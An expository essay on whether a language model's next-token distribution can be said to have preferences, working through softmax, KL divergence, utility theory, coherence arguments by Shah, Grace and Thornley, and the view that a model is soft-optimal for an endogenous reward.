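# Whether a conditional distribution over text can be said to have preferences

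## What a language model outputs and what a preference is

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training. People who use or study them often say that a model prefers short answers or would rather not discuss some subject. Philosophers and economists have defined preference fairly exactly, but for agents that choose between options, and it isn't obvious that a function from text to probabilities chooses anything.

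### From text to probabilities

The units of text are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way to build a vocabulary is to merge symbols that often appear next to each other. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. Its most common pair is ab, so ab becomes a new symbol d and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, so it becomes e and the string becomes ede. The same procedure, run on a large body of internet text, yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens.

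A model gives probabilities for one token at a time. That is enough to fix the probability of any text, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If a continuation has two tokens, and the first has probability 0.8 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.625, then the continuation has probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because this factorization is exact, the probabilities of tokens and the probabilities of longer continuations describe the same distribution. A conditional distribution over text is the whole function that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of each preceding text.

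As a running example, suppose the prompt (the text the model receives) is "After six weeks of drought, the farmer prayed for", and only three continuations are possible. A real model spreads probability over its entire vocabulary, but three options are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Continuation | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| A: "rain" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B: "clouds" | 0.3 | 1.20 |
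| C: "help" | 0.2 | 1.61 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the network's last layer as mapping the model's internal representation to one unrestricted number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08 have exponentials of about 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding ten to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, since only the differences between logits matter. So far, the logits are only the probabilities on another scale, since each is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant. Nothing yet makes them marks for how good each token is.

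Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of the figures in the last column, weighted by probability: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability. With three options, it is highest when they are equally likely, at about 1.10 nats, so the example is close to the maximum.

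Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose P is the example distribution and Q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence of Q from P is the average of ln(P/Q) weighted by P, which is about 0.05 nats. The divergence of P from Q is the average of ln(Q/P) weighted by Q, which is about 0.04 nats, so the order matters. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

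### Training on fixed text

Developers first train a model to predict existing text. They score each prediction by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "rain" a probability of 0.5 and "help" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.69 when the text continues with "rain" and 1.61 when it continues with "help". Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the total loss over an enormous corpus.

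What would the perfect score look like? Suppose continuations really occur with the frequencies in P while the model outputs Q. Then

expected log loss = entropy of P + KL divergence of Q from P

The entropy of P doesn't depend on the model. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest exactly when the model equals the data distribution, the distribution the text is treated as coming from. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 1.03 nats, and a model that outputs Q has an average loss of about 1.08. Baptista and colleagues derive the same result for whole sequences, where the excess loss is a sum of divergences, one per token position. *Discrete Flow Maps* (2026) also proves that minimizing this loss recovers the true conditional probabilities of the next token.

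A model that put all its probability on "rain", the most likely continuation, would have infinite loss the first time the text continued with "clouds". It would do better to give each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs.

The training text is fixed. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that during this stage, developers evaluate the model's probabilities on token histories from the corpus, rather than on tokens the model generated. The model's outputs therefore cannot change which text it is trained on next. A model with only this training is a base model.

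Real base models only approximate the data distribution, because one set of parameters has to serve every context and training only approximately minimizes the loss. The data distribution is itself partly an idealization. Baptista and colleagues define it by all the text on Earth, but developers train on a subset, after filtering out harmful material and duplicates, and they often rebalance the shares of prose, code and mathematics to improve benchmark results. Some human preferences therefore shape what the model will imitate before training starts.

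Post-training comes afterwards. It may apply the same log loss to a smaller, chosen set of texts, or it may use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, a reward function scores it, and training shifts the parameters towards higher scores. In the common version the reward approximates the judgments of human raters, and the objective is

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the earlier model

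where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the second term holds the model near its starting point. Here the model's own output does affect what it becomes. The assistants that most people know have all had some post-training, so an argument that works for a base model may fail for them.

### Who or what would have the preference

Suppose someone remarks that "the model prefers rain" in the example. There are at least four things the remark could be about.

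It could be about the training process, which has an objective in the plain sense that the training code computes a loss and changes the parameters to reduce it. But that objective concerns average loss over a corpus and has nothing to do with rain, and the process ends when training ends.

The subject could also be the distribution itself, the function that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the continuations every time it receives the prompt but does not select one.

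A separate procedure, called decoding, selects the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so on this prompt it always yields "rain". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it yields "rain" half the time and "help" one time in five. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw. The same distribution can therefore produce quite different behaviour. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable whole text, because every continuation of a likely first token may be unlikely.

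Finally, if anybody in the example wants rain, the farmer does. The farmer is a simulated character, whose words or deeds the model produces because the preceding text implies such a person. With the prompt "On the morning of her outdoor wedding, the bride prayed for", the likely next word is "sunshine", although the model's parameters are the same.

A good case for attributing preferences to a character in a text, the distribution over text, the training process or the trained function is not by itself a case for attributing them to the others. A farmer in a story can long for rain without the distribution longing for it, and a training process that lowers loss need not produce a function that tries to lower loss.

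### Preference, utility and expected utility

According to the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worthy of choice. The standard theory also requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if the agent can compare any two options, counting a tie as a comparison. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. When the number of options is finite, preferences meet both conditions if and only if a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 100, 2, 1.

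Theorists use lotteries to give meaning to the distances between the numbers. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. A theorist offers the traveller a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and adjusts the odds until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is worth 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The lottery's probability gives Bangkok's utility because the traveller is indifferent between the two options at those odds.

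The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but taking the umbrella would have expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The walker should also leave it if the original utilities stay and the chance of rain drops to 0.4, because leaving it then has expected utility 6. Somebody who saw only that the walker had left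 the umbrella at home could not tell whether the utilities or the chance of rain had changed.

The theory requires two lists of numbers, one for how likely things are and one for how good they are. A language model outputs only one list, which appears to be the first kind. Anyone who attributes preferences to the distribution has to explain where the second list comes from.

How easily a language model can be said to have preferences depends on what one takes a preference to be. Many economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice, and a machine could meet that definition fairly easily. Most philosophers and decision theorists take them to be judgments that explain choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes mentalists, who hold that machines lack the required mental states even if they behave as if choosing from a ranking. It also describes functionalists,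 who hold that a preference is whatever plays the right causal role in producing behaviour, whether in a machine or an animal.

Another mismatch is that the textbook chooser is deterministic. Given a menu, the set of options available in one choice, it picks the best option, or any of the best if there are ties. Someone who ranks A over B over C and faces all three takes A every time, but a language model that gives A a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.2 takes C in about a fifth of samples. One simple rule for inferring preference from choice counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent ever chooses X when Y is available. Once all three options have appeared in the samples, this rule counts each as at least as good as the others. It therefore treats the model as indifferent among them and ignores the difference between 0.5 and 0.2.

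Expected utility doesn't support treating the ranking as a preference either. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, sampling has an expected utility of 0.65, while always producing A has 1, so an agent with those utilities would have no reason to sample. Anyone who infers preferences from the probabilities therefore needs a theory in which choice is itself probabilistic, or must add something to the utilities that gives randomness value.

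### Two senses of "prefers"

In everyday speech, "the model prefers A to B" can mean that it assigns more probability to A or that it would bring about A rather than B if it could. People can easily expect one outcome and prefer another. For example, a doctor may think a relapse more likely than a recovery and do everything possible to prevent it. According to the encyclopedia, preferences concern matters of value, unlike opinions on matters of fact, and a probability looks like an opinion on a matter of fact.

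Text can also be probable without being preferred. After "The forecast gave the farmer no hope: tomorrow would be", the word "dry" is very probable, although the story's only character dreads dry weather. It would be a mistake to conclude from this probability that something in the computer favours drought.

A doctor's estimate that a patient will relapse doesn't cause the relapse, but when a program samples from a language model, a probability of 0.5 for "rain" makes the word appear half the time. Assigning more probability to a word is therefore nearly the same as producing it more often. It doesn't follow that the model brings about the events its words describe, since a higher probability for the word "rain" doesn't make rain more likely to fall on a field.

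Even for words, the second sense requires something more. If writing "clouds" now would make "rain" far more frequent over the next ten sentences, a system trying to produce "rain" would raise the probability of "clouds" for that reason. A function that matched its data would raise it only if the data had the same pattern.

The question is whether a function that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three continuations thereby ranks them, or anything else, in a sense that adds information beyond those probabilities. Finding a utility function that the model maximizes won't settle this, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. On one view, every language model already maximizes a reward, because its distribution is the best possible policy for a suitably defined reward. A related view treats the probabilities as evidence of utilities, as economists treat the frequencies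 of human choices. Others hold that a predictor has only estimates of what comes next and no preferences about the world, or that preferences enter only when some procedure selects text from the distribution.

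## Why any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function

Every system maximizes some utility function, because we can always construct one once we know what the system does. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah used this construction against an argument common among people worried about advanced AI. That argument starts from coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent whose choices violate expected utility theory is following a strategy that some other strategy is sure to beat. According to the argument, a superintelligent system wouldn't make mistakes of this kind that humans could spot, so it would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and many people think such maximizers are dangerous. Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would look like a maximizer, but objects that a twitching robot does too.

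### From a policy to a utility function

We assume for now that the system's policy gives exactly one action after every possible history, where a history is the complete record of what the system has observed and done so far. We can then define a utility function that assigns 1 to a complete run if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The system always produces a run with utility 1, whatever its surroundings do. No policy can get more than 1, so the system maximizes expected utility.

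Shah defines the function one step at a time, with U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. This definition can fail if a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, which burns out its motor after 10 steps, but the motor would last for 100 steps if the robot rested on the first one. The robot scores 10, while a robot that rested once and then twitched would score 99, so the policy does not maximize total utility. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because it reduces the second robot's total to 0.

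A robot that can twitch left or right and runs for three steps has eight possible sequences of twitches. If it goes left, right, left, the recipe gives that sequence utility 1 and the other seven 0. If it had gone right, right, left, the recipe would have given that sequence the 1 instead. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its motor and power supply, but if this robot breaks down at noon, the recipe gives utility 1 to breaking down at noon.

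Shah gives two more examples, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Both maximize expected utility for some utility function, but he finds it hard to see either as wanting anything. An even simpler construction gives every history the same utility, which makes every policy optimal and the system indifferent among all histories.

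### The recipe applied to text

With greedy decoding, a language model is a policy of this kind. It always completes the drought prompt with "rain", so the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to "rain" and 0 to "clouds" and "help". A broken model that answered every prompt with "help" would also maximize a utility function.

Sampling is harder to describe this way, because the program can write different words after the same text. If only the words have utilities, the sampler maximizes expected utility only when the words it chooses among have equal utility. Otherwise, it would get a higher expected utility by always writing the word with the highest utility.

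But a program that samples needs a source of random numbers, and we can count the random number as part of the history. Say the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "rain" if it is below 0.5, "clouds" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "help" if it is above 0.8. Give utility 1 whenever the word matches the draw. Sampling now has an expected utility of 1, while always writing "rain" has 0.5 and always writing "help" has 0.2. The function fits the sampler perfectly, and what it rewards is obedience to a random number generator. (Adding a bonus for randomness yields a different reward that also makes the model optimal, and some people take that one much more seriously.)

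A utility function constructed this way doesn't help us predict the model's behaviour. A function fitted to the farmer's prompt assigns no values to continuations of the prompt about the bride who prays for sunshine, and we would already need to know what the model writes there to add them.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Although any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function, a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s sets conditions on which agents maximize expected utility. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit an expected utility function if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prize into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff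 and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Continuity means that if the traveller ranks Bangkok between Cardiff and Amsterdam, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam must be better than a sure trip to Bangkok, and some other gamble between them must be worse.

This result is substantial because ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among ten destinations, including all 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries. It also rules out some patterns of choice. No utility function over cities fits a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok but, when offered two coin tosses that differ only in which of those cities is a prize, takes the one with Bangkok.

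However, the theorem assumes preferences, so it can't be used to determine which systems have them. It also doesn't specify what the outcomes are, and Shah's construction relies on this. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap his cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. He has his cherry back and is three cents poorer. If outcomes are states of the world, meaning who holds what at a given moment, then no utility function on which more money is better is consistent with all three trades. If outcomes are whole histories, he may simply prefer the history in which he makes all three trades.

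People care about how things happen as well as how they end up, so utilities over snapshots of the world leave out things that matter to them. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't swindled them. Shah adds that there is no reason to assume an AI system's utilities would be over snapshots.

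Utility functions over histories, on the other hand, rule out almost no behaviour. If the world is deterministic and we know the system's policy, its actions lead to definite histories and it never faces a lottery, so the independence and continuity axioms don't apply. That leaves roughly transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

This problem is worse for language models. A model's input is all the preceding text, so its situation is already a history, with no separate present state like the fruit in the man's hand. An interpreter who wants coarser outcomes, such as "the story ends with rain", has to choose them, because the model's probabilities don't determine them.

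### Dreier on options that never come twice

The philosopher James Dreier made much the same point in *Rational Preference* (1996), an article on decision theory. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Her preferences seem circular. But the option she turned down on Monday was Y-on-Monday-instead-of-X, and the one she took on Tuesday was Y-on-Tuesday-instead-of-Z. If options are distinguished this way, she never faced the same one twice, and her preferences are not circular.

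Philosophers use the term "fine individuation" for treating the same option in different circumstances as different outcomes. This is sometimes sensible, since a guest may take the smaller slice of cake at a party and the larger one at home without being inconsistent. Dreier worries that if any difference can distinguish two outcomes, the axioms become trivial, because no behaviour could violate them. He also thinks it misleading to advise people to maximize expected utility, because someone who obeys the axioms does so automatically and someone who violates them has no utility function to maximize.

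His solution is to ask the woman. If she says that the day and the alternative made no difference to her, she really is inconsistent. This works because we treat her answer as evidence, beyond the choices themselves, of how she sees the options. It is much less clear that it works for a language model, because the model's answer is more text from the same distribution, and the recipe assigns that answer a utility of 1 too.

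### Knowing the response to every input

Many different goals could explain an hour of a robot's behaviour, but perhaps only because we usually see so little of what a robot does. We can observe far more of a language model's behaviour, because we can type in any prompt, restart the model in exactly the same state and read off the probabilities.

Shah's construction already assumes that we know the policy for every possible history, including histories that never occur, so extra prompts only add entries to the utility function. Still, in discussing the post, Shah granted that the claim that a system maximizes expected utility isn't vacuous if we know its counterfactual behaviour. A small example shows how the two positions are compatible.

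Suppose a model is given three prompts, each asking it to choose between two words, and it always picks "rain" over "clouds", "clouds" over "help", and "help" over "rain". If a word counts as the same outcome in every prompt, no utility function fits these choices, because "rain" would need a higher utility than "clouds", "clouds" than "help", and "help" than "rain". If an outcome is instead a prompt together with its answer, there are six outcomes, and the model maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the three that occur and 0 to the other three.

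Restarting the model removes one of Dreier's excuses, since the restarted model can't tell Monday from Tuesday. But the prompts are still different texts. Knowing every response is informative only if we assume that some of these differences don't matter, and that assumption about the system doesn't come from the responses.

### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that no behaviour is strictly incompatible with maximizing expected utility, but she thinks people conclude too much from this, because coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others without ruling any out.

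She also points out that something can look coherent without being coherent. For example, an assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accept an upgrade to $7 for added morning classes, and then take a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted precisely this sequence. But if the program has something like preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

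Grace expects pressure of this kind to come from the system itself, from its makers and from competition with more coherent systems. She also expects the results to be fairly ordinary. For example, a creature willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to come to value some intricate sequence of trades.

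The difficulty lies in the phrase "something like preferences", which Grace illustrates with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off eventually. The example shows that identical behaviour can have importantly different causes. But it works because we know what it is for a person to want to go to the sea, and we have no comparable knowledge of what to look for inside a language model.

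Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed this point in the discussion under Grace's essay, arguing that she had moved from behaviour to internal preferences without saying what an internal preference is. She comes closest in a footnote, where she suggests that it depends on whether something tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again describes behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies.

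Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. He argued that it doesn't follow that people have health points just because one could prove theorems about health points and real people die if they take too much damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theory of health points would be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but he wouldn't want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.

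Ngo seems to have the stronger argument if the question is whether a language model has preferences at all. Grace herself allows that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise claims some pressure towards coherence only for systems that are already minimally goal-directed. Shah, replying to Grace, agreed that a system with weak goals might come under pressure to develop stronger ones. But he doubted that a system would have weak goals just because it was intelligent, and he thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

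Ronny Fernandez (2019) had suggested a different repair, which doesn't depend on a system's internals. He would call a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. The twitching robot would fail this test, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts it as well as a much longer program that models the whole world and works out which movement the robot's utility function favours. Shah replied that the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting. For example, some of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals, and that may be the best model of a laptop they have.

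### Thornley on incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected to an earlier step in the coherence arguments. People often cite theorems as proof that an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will end up with something worse than it could have had. According to Thornley, none of these theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, isn't about ending up worse off. Other arguments do reach that conclusion, but they need extra assumptions, and he thinks some of those are doubtful.

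Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, as she might be between two ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

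Someone with gaps in her preferences can avoid losing money through them if she never takes anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she is offered the egg with a dollar, or else a later choice between the album and the egg alone, she may move on to the later choice, because she has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so without the rule she may then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off than if she had accepted the first offer. With the rule, she takes the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with a dollar she turned down. The rule never requires her to act against a preference.

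One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. This is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can't count as maximizing expected utility, meaning the preferences the agent actually has. This is compatible with Shah's claim that any agent can, because Shah means whatever preferences we can read into its behaviour. The woman with the album has gaps in her preferences, but the recipe will still produce a complete utility function over histories that her choices maximize. So the recipe can get preferences wrong even for someone who certainly has some.

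Preferences may also cover only a small part of the world. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which play far better than any human but evaluate only legal moves and do not hack their way out of the game. Similarly, a system could rank texts very well without ranking the things they describe.

### Whether training excludes the odd utility functions

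Some of Shah's critics think that training rules out bizarre utility functions over histories, even though the theorems can't. Reinforcement learning often scores a system on the outcomes it produces. A system that paid pennies to trade fruit in a circle would score poorly, and training would remove the habit. On this view, there is no need to worry about these utility functions, because no realistic process would produce a system that had them.

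This is a good argument, but Shah attacked a different one. This one relies on facts about how people build these systems, while his claim was that the mathematics alone doesn't yield goals. In the original post, he wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build an intelligent agent that just twitches.

The strength of the argument also depends on how the model was trained. A base model learns only from fixed text, so training penalizes cyclic choices only if they are rare in the data. The argument is stronger for chat assistants, because reinforcement learning scores what they write. Even then, training only changes which behaviour we get, and the recipe will still give a utility function that fits it.

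### What a utility function would have to exclude

Something is evidence of preference only if it is more likely when a system has preferences than when it doesn't. We can construct a utility function for any behaviour, so the existence of one isn't evidence for preferences. It isn't evidence against them either, since a mother who loves her children also maximizes such a function. But if a system contains an explicit utility function and acts by maximizing it, Shah would expect it to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple.

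Some utility function fits any behaviour, so finding one is informative only if we restrict the functions we consider. Suppose we ask a model to choose between every pair from a list of five words, and we require each word to have one utility, whatever it appears beside. The ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of answers, and only 120 of them fit a ranking without ties. With ten words there are 45 pairs, and a model that answered at random would fit a ranking about once in ten million tries. Passing this test would therefore be evidence that the model's choices follow a consistent ranking.

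Describing a system as maximizing a utility function may not show that it has preferences. A program that always picks the word that comes first in the alphabet fits that description, which is why people who want more than a redescription also ask whether the utility function is simple and whether it predicts anything new.

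## The view that every language model already maximizes a reward

Some researchers think that a language model's probabilities already encode a reward function, and that the model is the best possible policy for it. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims to find such a reward inside any model trained to predict the next token. Shah's construction also yields a utility function for any model, but it only gives 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it. Li and colleagues' reward comes in degrees and rests on an objective that developers use in practice, expected reward plus a bonus for randomness.

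### Why expected reward alone favours a single text

Suppose a policy writes "rain", "clouds" and "help" with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, and the three words have rewards r_A, r_B and r_C. Its expected reward is

p_A × r_A + p_B × r_B + p_C × r_C

Moving 0.01 of probability from "help" to "rain" changes this sum by 0.01 × (r_A − r_C), no matter how much probability "rain" already has. If "rain" alone has the highest reward, every such move increases the sum, and the best policy always writes "rain". If two words tie for the highest reward, any split between them is equally good. Sampling from all three words is therefore optimal only when their rewards are equal, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

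Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarization and story generation in which training on reward alone made a model's text less fluent and less varied. A better reward function wouldn't prevent the collapse, because even if the reward captured human taste perfectly, the optimal story-writing model would tell the single best story every time.

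### Adding a bonus for randomness

The usual remedy is to add entropy to the objective:

expected reward + α × entropy

Here α is a positive number that sets the weight given to randomness. Entropy is the average of −ln p, so a word the policy almost never writes has a very large bonus, and no word ends up with zero probability.

To find the best policy, take the exponential of each word's reward divided by α, and let Z be the sum of these exponentials. Dividing each one by Z gives a distribution q, where q = exp(r/α)/Z. It follows that r = α ln q + α ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

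α ln Z − α × KL divergence of q from p

The first term doesn't depend on the policy p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals q, so q is the only optimal policy. A policy optimal in this sense is called soft-optimal. The formula for q is the softmax function again, with rewards divided by α in place of logits.

Suppose each word's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and α is 1. Taking the exponential of each reward gives back the word's probability. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the optimal policy is the model itself.

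| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Slightly sharper: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| All equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| Always "rain": 1, 0, 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Each policy scores lower than the model by exactly the divergence between them. Without the entropy column, the last policy would score highest. The best policy under the same reward is therefore to sample from the model if randomness has value, and to decode greedily if it has none.

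Other values of α give policies in between. With the same rewards and α at 0.5, the optimal policy squares the probabilities and rescales them, as a decoding temperature of 0.5 does, which raises "rain" from 0.5 to about 0.66. As α approaches zero, the probability of the single best option approaches one, a limit that *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) derives for choice in general.

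The probabilities don't determine α, however. Doubling both the rewards and α leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we can describe the same model as having strong preferences and a strong taste for variety, or weak versions of both. The probabilities also don't establish that variety has any value, since a chooser whose utilities fluctuate at random can produce the same probabilities.

### From words to whole texts

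A model produces one token at a time, but how good a text is may depend on all of it. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert rewards for whole texts into probabilities for single tokens, and back.

Suppose the drought prompt has four possible completions. One starts with "rain" and has a total reward of 1, and the other three start with "clouds" and have a total reward of 0.5 each. With α at 1, the soft-optimal policy gives each text a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponentials are about 2.72 for the "rain" text and 1.65 for each "clouds" text, and all four add up to about 7.66. The policy therefore starts with "rain" about 35% of the time and with "clouds" about 65% of the time, even though the "rain" text has the highest reward, because "clouds" has more good continuations.

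To choose the first word correctly, the policy needs a number for what each word leads to. Write V(s) for the soft value of a partial text s, and q(s, a) for the score of adding token a to it (this q is a score, not the distribution above). The soft Bellman equation relates them:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a)

V(s) = ln of the sum of exp(q(s, a)) over all tokens a

A token's score is its immediate reward plus the soft value of the text it creates, or just the reward if the token ends the text. In the example, the soft value is 1 after "rain" and ln(3 × 1.65), or about 1.60, after "clouds". If the first word has no reward of its own, these are also the two words' scores, and softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the highest score instead of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which would make "rain" the better choice.

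Blondel and colleagues derive this equation from the rule that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We can also use it in reverse, treating a model's logits as scores and subtracting the soft value of the next partial text to recover a reward for each token. This correspondence between sets of logits and reward functions of this kind is one-to-one. They also prove that a model scoring whole texts and a model predicting tokens reach the same minimum loss on the same data. In tests with tiny models, the two kinds had nearly identical loss curves throughout training.

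The exact correspondence assumes that the model could store a separate score for every token after every partial text. A real network has to approximate these scores, and Blondel and colleagues show that the resulting divergence is at most twice the maximum text length times the largest error in any score. Recovering rewards from logits takes little computation, but the computation needed to get logits from rewards grows exponentially with the length of the text.

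They regard the result as insight into how a model that only predicts the next token can plan ahead. A high score for "clouds" would then partly reflect the texts it makes possible. But the division between immediate reward and future value depends on the logits, which the probabilities alone don't determine. Adding a constant to all the logits after a text changes no probability, so we can choose the constants to make every logit equal a log probability. The soft value is then ln 1, or zero, everywhere, so each token's reward is its own log probability and future value adds nothing to the scores.

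### What the probabilities leave open

The "clouds" example now has two reward functions. The first gives 0 for the opening word and 1 or 0.5 for the ending. The second gives −1.04 for "rain" and 0 for its ending, and it gives −0.44 for "clouds" and −1.10 for each of its endings. The totals under the second function are −1.04 and −1.54. They differ by 0.5, as the totals under the first function do, so both functions make the same policy soft-optimal.

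Such changes are known as reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. The method assigns an arbitrary number to each partial text, then adds to each token's reward the number for the text up to and including that token minus the number for the text before it. Over a whole response, these additions sum to the last number minus the first. If every finished text has the number zero, the sum depends only on the prompt's number, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

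The per-token reward therefore contains one free number for every partial text, so the probabilities don't determine how the reward is divided among the words. They do determine the differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt, in units of α, but not the differences between prompts. We can't work out from the model's output whether "rain" after the farmer's prompt is worth more or less than "sunshine" after the bride's, although someone with preferences about how the world goes could presumably compare the two.

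*LC-ERD* (2026), which works with the same kind of reward, claims to remove this ambiguity by choosing the reward function with the smallest norm, a measure of the function's size. This picks out one function, but only because the researcher has decided that smaller functions are better. Li and colleagues themselves say that even complete knowledge of an expert's policy would not reveal the expert's true reward.

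### Reading a reward off a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Li and colleagues consider a standard version of the problem, in which an expert is soft-optimal for an unknown reward. They show that solving it means maximizing the log probability of the expert's tokens, which is how developers train language models anyway. The trained model's logits are therefore a solution, and the soft Bellman equation turns them into what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward:

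r(s, a) = α × ln(probability of a after s) + V(s) − V(s followed by a)

The two soft values are shaping terms. When the rewards are summed over a complete response, all the soft values cancel except the prompt's, so the response's total reward is α times its log probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

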